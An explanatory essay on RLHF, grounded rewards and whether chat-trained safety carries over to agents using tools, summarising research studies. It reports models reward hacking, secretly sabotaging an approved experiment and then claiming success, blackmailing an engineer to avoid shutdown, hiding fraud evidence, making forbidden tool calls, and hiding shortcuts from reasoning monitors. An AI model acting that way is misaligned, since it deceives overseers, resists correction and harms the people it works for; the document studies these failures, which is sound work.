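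Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program. They also cite AlphaZero, which discovered new strategies for chess and Go through self-play.

Silver and Sutton still give people a role. They count a person who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty as part of the environment, whereas an expert who only reads the recipe is prejudging the cake. For broad goals such as getting fitter, they suggest a reward function that combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would gradually adjust the combination.

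The second step of their argument holds only where raters can't recognise a good result. Christiano and colleagues' raters could not have produced a backflip, but they could recognise one, and OpenAI reports that some of the Atari agents reached superhuman performance. Human judgement limits a system when people can no longer tell better results from worse, which can be well beyond the level they can reach themselves. People reach that limit sooner when judging an obscure historical claim than when judging a backflip.

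Grounded rewards can also measure the wrong thing. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit, visits and likes. Likes and the thumbs-up ratings users gave GPT-4o are both real events in the world, but a model can earn either with flattery. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback correct the reward function, which still depends on people noticing problems. They accept that this doesn't guarantee alignment, and that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. Real consequences can also be slow to appear. A drug trial takes months or years, whereas a rater can compare two answers in a minute.

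In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a related complaint by imagining the Go program AlphaGo trained by RLHF. People would compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, a reward model would learn which positions they liked, and the program would learn to reach them. He expects this to fail because the reward model would measure how good a position looks to people, not whether it leads to a win, and because the program would soon find absurd positions that the reward model happens to score highly.

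Both reasons concern the source of the reward, not the number of steps. Karpathy's imaginary AlphaGo would still play whole games, with every move changing the board, so it would belong in the same cell of the table as the backflipping robot. That robot did learn from comparisons, so his example depends partly on the choice of Go, in which even experts can't reliably say which of two positions a superhuman player should prefer. The title is also an exaggeration by the usual definition, because a bandit problem is a simple kind of reinforcement learning. His claim is better read as being about how far training can improve a system. Optimising a learned score works for a limited time, while AlphaGo could keep improving because the rules of the game determined its reward.

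Karpathy considers RLHF useful, partly because people can often pick the best of several answers that they couldn't have written. He also explained that developers hadn't replaced it because nobody has an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke, whereas a win at Go is easy to verify.

In August 2024 Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 have since applied it at scale to mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. This addresses only part of his complaint, because jokes and summaries still need a judge. The Decoder reports that Karpathy later turned to environments as the next source of training data. He thinks the main difficulty is building a large, varied and high-quality collection of them, much as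 earlier models needed a large collection of text.

### Whether checked answers take a model beyond its base

If consequences can teach a model things that no rater knows, training on checked answers should produce abilities that the base model lacked. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

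$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Training can make a model more reliable on a single attempt while narrowing the range of problems it solves. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. With one attempt at each, it averages 6%, and with 256 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If training raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to 0.01%, the average for one attempt rises to 30%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls to about 51%.

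Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from several developers. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on 821 similar problems and on MATH500, a standard test. This table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Similar problems, 1 attempt | Similar problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
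|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 steps, with hardly any loss in the range of problems the model could solve. Further training made the model only a little more reliable and narrowed that range more. Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms. On MATH500, all six trained models solved slightly more problems in 256 attempts than the base model did. On the similar problems, three did slightly better than the base model and three did worse. So the narrowing was clear after long training, but not every method produced it immediately.

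Yue and colleagues then looked at which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, a base model solved 23 with enough attempts, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. They concluded that the training made existing solutions more likely and didn't create new ones. A model trained instead to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

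A model given many attempts might reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one valid solution by the base model for five of six problems, and by the trained model for four of six. The sample is small, but the programming results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

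A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution needs 50 correct steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost always fail. If training raises the figure to 98% per step, the model succeeds 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but on long tasks like this, selecting better steps can amount to adding an ability. The problems in these tests were mostly short enough for the base model to succeed within a few hundred attempts.

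Yue and colleagues suggest that the original training on text both helps and limits the model. It makes sensible attempts likely, but an attempt that departs from familiar patterns is usually wrong and so receives no reward. The researchers call for better exploration and for training over several turns, in which the model can revise its work after feedback from an environment. They leave open whether much more training would change the result.

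*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. A curriculum usually presents easier problems before harder ones, which could matter for GRPO. If a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, almost no group of eight responses contains a success to learn from. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to 5%, about a third of the groups contain one. Yue and colleagues' result may then reflect how developers chose the training problems as much as any limit of the method.

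In 2026 AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics, which shows that systems that began by learning from human text can go beyond what people know, at least in that field. To find out how much reinforcement learning contributed, a developer would have to give the same base model, without that training, the same tools and as many attempts.

These proofs also do not show that the same approach works for ordinary chat requests. A proof checker examines every step of an argument, so its reward covers nearly everything that makes a proof correct. No such checker exists for advice about a difficult colleague, and the consequences of that advice may take months to appear.

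## Chat-trained behaviour when the model acts

Suppose a user who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon asks an agent to add that claim to a school's website. The agent could reply that the claim is false and leave the website unchanged. Or it could send the same reply but publish the claim anyway. A rater who reads only the reply would give both the same score.

Chat training should also help when a model acts, because the same parameters produce its replies and its tool calls, and a tool call is itself a short piece of text. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and about code after seeing few examples of either. If ranked answers teach a model to behave like a careful, honest assistant in conversation, it may also behave that way when it uses tools.

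Chat-trained behaviour may not carry over to tool use because RLHF optimises the policy only on its training prompts. If these are all chat requests, two policies that answer every chat request alike do equally well in training, even if one would misuse any tool it received. Good conduct with tools then depends entirely on how the network generalises. The reward model has the same gap, because its raters never compared two tool calls. Small risks of error at each step can also add up over a long task, as they can over the tokens of a long response.

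### Refusing in words and in tool calls

Refusals are fairly easy to compare between chat and tool use, because a program can check whether a model made a forbidden tool call. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appeared once as plain chat and twice with tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. Twenty fixed rules identified unsafe calls, for example those that requested protected data or lacked a required approval.

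This table shows the results for harmful requests under ordinary prompting. The last column follows from the researchers' other figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 63% | 13% | 24% |
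| Command R, 7 billion | 67% | 10% | 14% |

All five models made fewer unsafe calls on the requests they had refused in chat, so a written refusal helps predict how a model will act, though only slightly for Qwen3. Even this link may arise because some requests are more obviously harmful than others. The prompts with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording changed along with the setting. Command R's figures are low mostly because it rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

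Explicit safety instructions reduced the rate of unsafe calls on requests the models refused in chat. For Gemma, the rate was 3% with these instructions and 25% with a neutral description of the model's role. For Qwen3, the rates were 39% and 63%.

Gupta and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates harmful chat requests from harmless ones. In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when tools were present, and in all five, weaker activity was associated with unsafe tool calls. But restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. The weaker activity is therefore only part of the explanation for unsafe calls.

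In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models from around the start of 2026 with requests designed to get them to break rules. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in writing. When given safety instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made forbidden calls in 1% of the cases where it refused in writing, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 31%.

Claude's 1% is a good result, but the test can't show whether Claude would tell good tool calls from bad ones in a job where some calls are allowed and others aren't. Without the safety instructions, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs, and when any of the six models did use tools, it usually broke a rule. In most of the subject areas, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so making no call was often the right response.

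Neither study changed a model's training, so neither can show how much of the models' caution came from chat training. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy did change it in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026). They gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a tool that fetches a web page. At first, 33.6% of the calls made for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. Fetching a page does no damage by itself, but an average of 74.5% of the responses that followed such calls were harmful across the models.

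The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with answers. None of these examples contained a tool call, but in three models the training reduced tool calls in response to new harmful requests by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points. These three models still fetched the page for at least 95% of harmless requests.

In the other four cases, two models stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one produced repeated tool-call tokens, and one lost part of its normal tool use. The researchers trained each model only once and used demonstrations rather than rankings. Fewer tool calls also don't guarantee less harm. Before this training, one Mistral model fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests but gave a harmful response to 67%, mostly from memory.

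### Chat training after a model has learned to cheat

The best-known evidence that RLHF can improve chat and leave actions unchanged comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. The experiment had four steps:

1. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through further training on artificial documents.
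2. They trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where these cheats worked. The model learned to use them.
3. They tested it in unrelated situations. It now cooperated with malicious people, pretended to share its developers' aims and sabotaged work. When they had it work on code for safety research, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time.
4. They applied RLHF using ordinary chat-like prompts.

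After the fourth step, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still badly in agentic ones. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked. A more varied set of RLHF prompts reduced the bad behaviour. This suggests that RLHF can improve how a model acts as an agent if the prompts include situations like the ones it will face.

The set-up was partly artificial, because the researchers told the model about the cheats and chose tasks where the cheats worked. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, say that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover such cheats without this help. However, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, argue that documents about cheating could easily end up in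 ordinary training data.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the first three steps with four open models, using programming problems with deliberate loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most settings. When information about the loopholes came only from about 70,000 artificial documents, the two Olmo 3 models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

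The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than in Anthropic's experiments. Among the models that learned to cheat from documents, the average misalignment score ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, and most of that came from one test about framing a colleague. The model with the highest average score framed the colleague 65% of the time, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% and 5.5% of two sets of plain questions. In two of the four models, the documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found. Some of the harm may therefore have come from reading about cheating rather than practising it.

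Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of coding tasks with loopholes, which the models found on their own. Both models came to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. They also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, especially those similar to the training tasks. But their scores on Anthropic's misalignment tests, including the agentic ones, stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training.

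Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a new character. The documents in the earlier experiments may have presented cheating as a trait of a bad AI, and a model could then adopt that whole character. They also accept that their training may have been too weak to produce wider effects. Both models had already been through their developers' post-training, and their general conduct survived, but they did not stay obedient. Partway through training, the researchers added an instruction never to cheat, and cheating dropped briefly and then returned.

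These follow-ups cast doubt on how often cheating leads to wider misbehaviour. They don't test the finding about RLHF, because neither team applied chat training afterwards. But if reinforcement learning tends to teach narrow habits, the good habits a model learns in chat may be narrow too.

### Chat data that did change an agent's conduct

Anthropic has also reported a gap of this kind in its released models. Its agentic misalignment tests put a model to work in a fictional organisation and give it a chance to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training was RLHF on chats without tools. The company says this was enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents. When it ran a smaller version of that training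 on a smaller model, the misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of extra fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer account of this work. The table gives the model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests.

| Extra training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI declines temptations similar to those in the tests | 15% |
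| The same kind of situation, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 3% |
| A larger set with such explanations | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma, in chat only | 1% |

The advice data involved no tools, and the user faced the dilemma, not the AI. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests. Chat data can therefore change how a model acts, and in this experiment the quality of the answers mattered more than how closely the situations matched the tests. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

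The advice data consisted of demonstrations, so this doesn't show that ranked answers would have done the same. Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects when the rewards were suitable. But when they used the reward model from their RLHF training to choose which examples of resisting temptation to train on, the result was even worse than the 15% in the table. They think the reward model's scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in these situations.

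They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that training teaches a character. It also suggests a weakness in relying on one, because the good conduct is partly tied to the Claude character and carries over less well when the model plays a different one.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the user messages from their chat training but added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The model improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the experiment can't show which one helped.

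Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail, except one that scored near zero, but a low score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on test-like scenarios.

### Honesty during long tasks

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed newer models in simulated jobs to search for failures. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent and objected to an experiment the project's leader had approved. It secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. When the leader asked detailed questions about the run, it admitted what it had done.

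Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another 8. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once in 20 runs. The other ten models never did in 200 runs combined, although all of them sometimes interfered without permission and told the team. In this scenario, honesty carried over to agentic work better than instruction-following did. The researchers had refined the scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the figures don't rank the models fairly. Gemini also wrote in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

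In another simulation, the founder of a failing company asked GPT-5.5 to help close it down. The model sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, wrote a reply that left out a suspicious payment to the founder, and removed that payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another run, it recognised the problem at the start and refused to send the figure. The harm was easy to miss because each request looked like ordinary office work and the evidence of fraud was spread across several files. A rater who saw one of these steps as a single chat answer might well have approved it.

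### When a penalty changes only the words

Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, so developers can judge that text too. Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this reasoning as well, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

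Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, so it does not seem to have cheated less. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the words used in the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

The formula for the best policy shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves a task honestly half the time, takes a shortcut and says so 45% of the time, and takes one silently 5% of the time. An honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, because it often fails, and a shortcut earns 1. A penalty then takes 0.8 from any response whose reasoning mentions the shortcut. With $\beta = 0.25$, training gives these results:

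| | Honest attempt | Shortcut, mentioned | Shortcut, silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Trained without the penalty | 6% | 85% | 9% |
| Trained with the penalty | 31% | 19% | 51% |

In this invented case, the penalty helps somewhat, because the model would take even more shortcuts without it. But the total share of shortcuts still rises from 50% to about 69%, while mentioned shortcuts fall to less than half their starting level. A penalty of the same size on every shortcut, mentioned or not, would leave honest attempts at about 60%. This requires detecting shortcuts from the solution rather than from what the model writes about it.

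Google's evidence comes from a small training run that was not part of any released model. When the company hid the reasoning from the penalty in a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that penalising the reasoning caused the drop. Google now cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Golechha and colleagues saw a similar split between words and actions under a different kind of pressure. When they trained the larger Olmo model with a stronger KL penalty, it more often described an honest attempt in its reasoning and then cheated. One possible explanation is that the KL penalty applies to every token. The code for a cheat can be short, so the reward outweighs the added penalty, whereas changing pages of reasoning would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.
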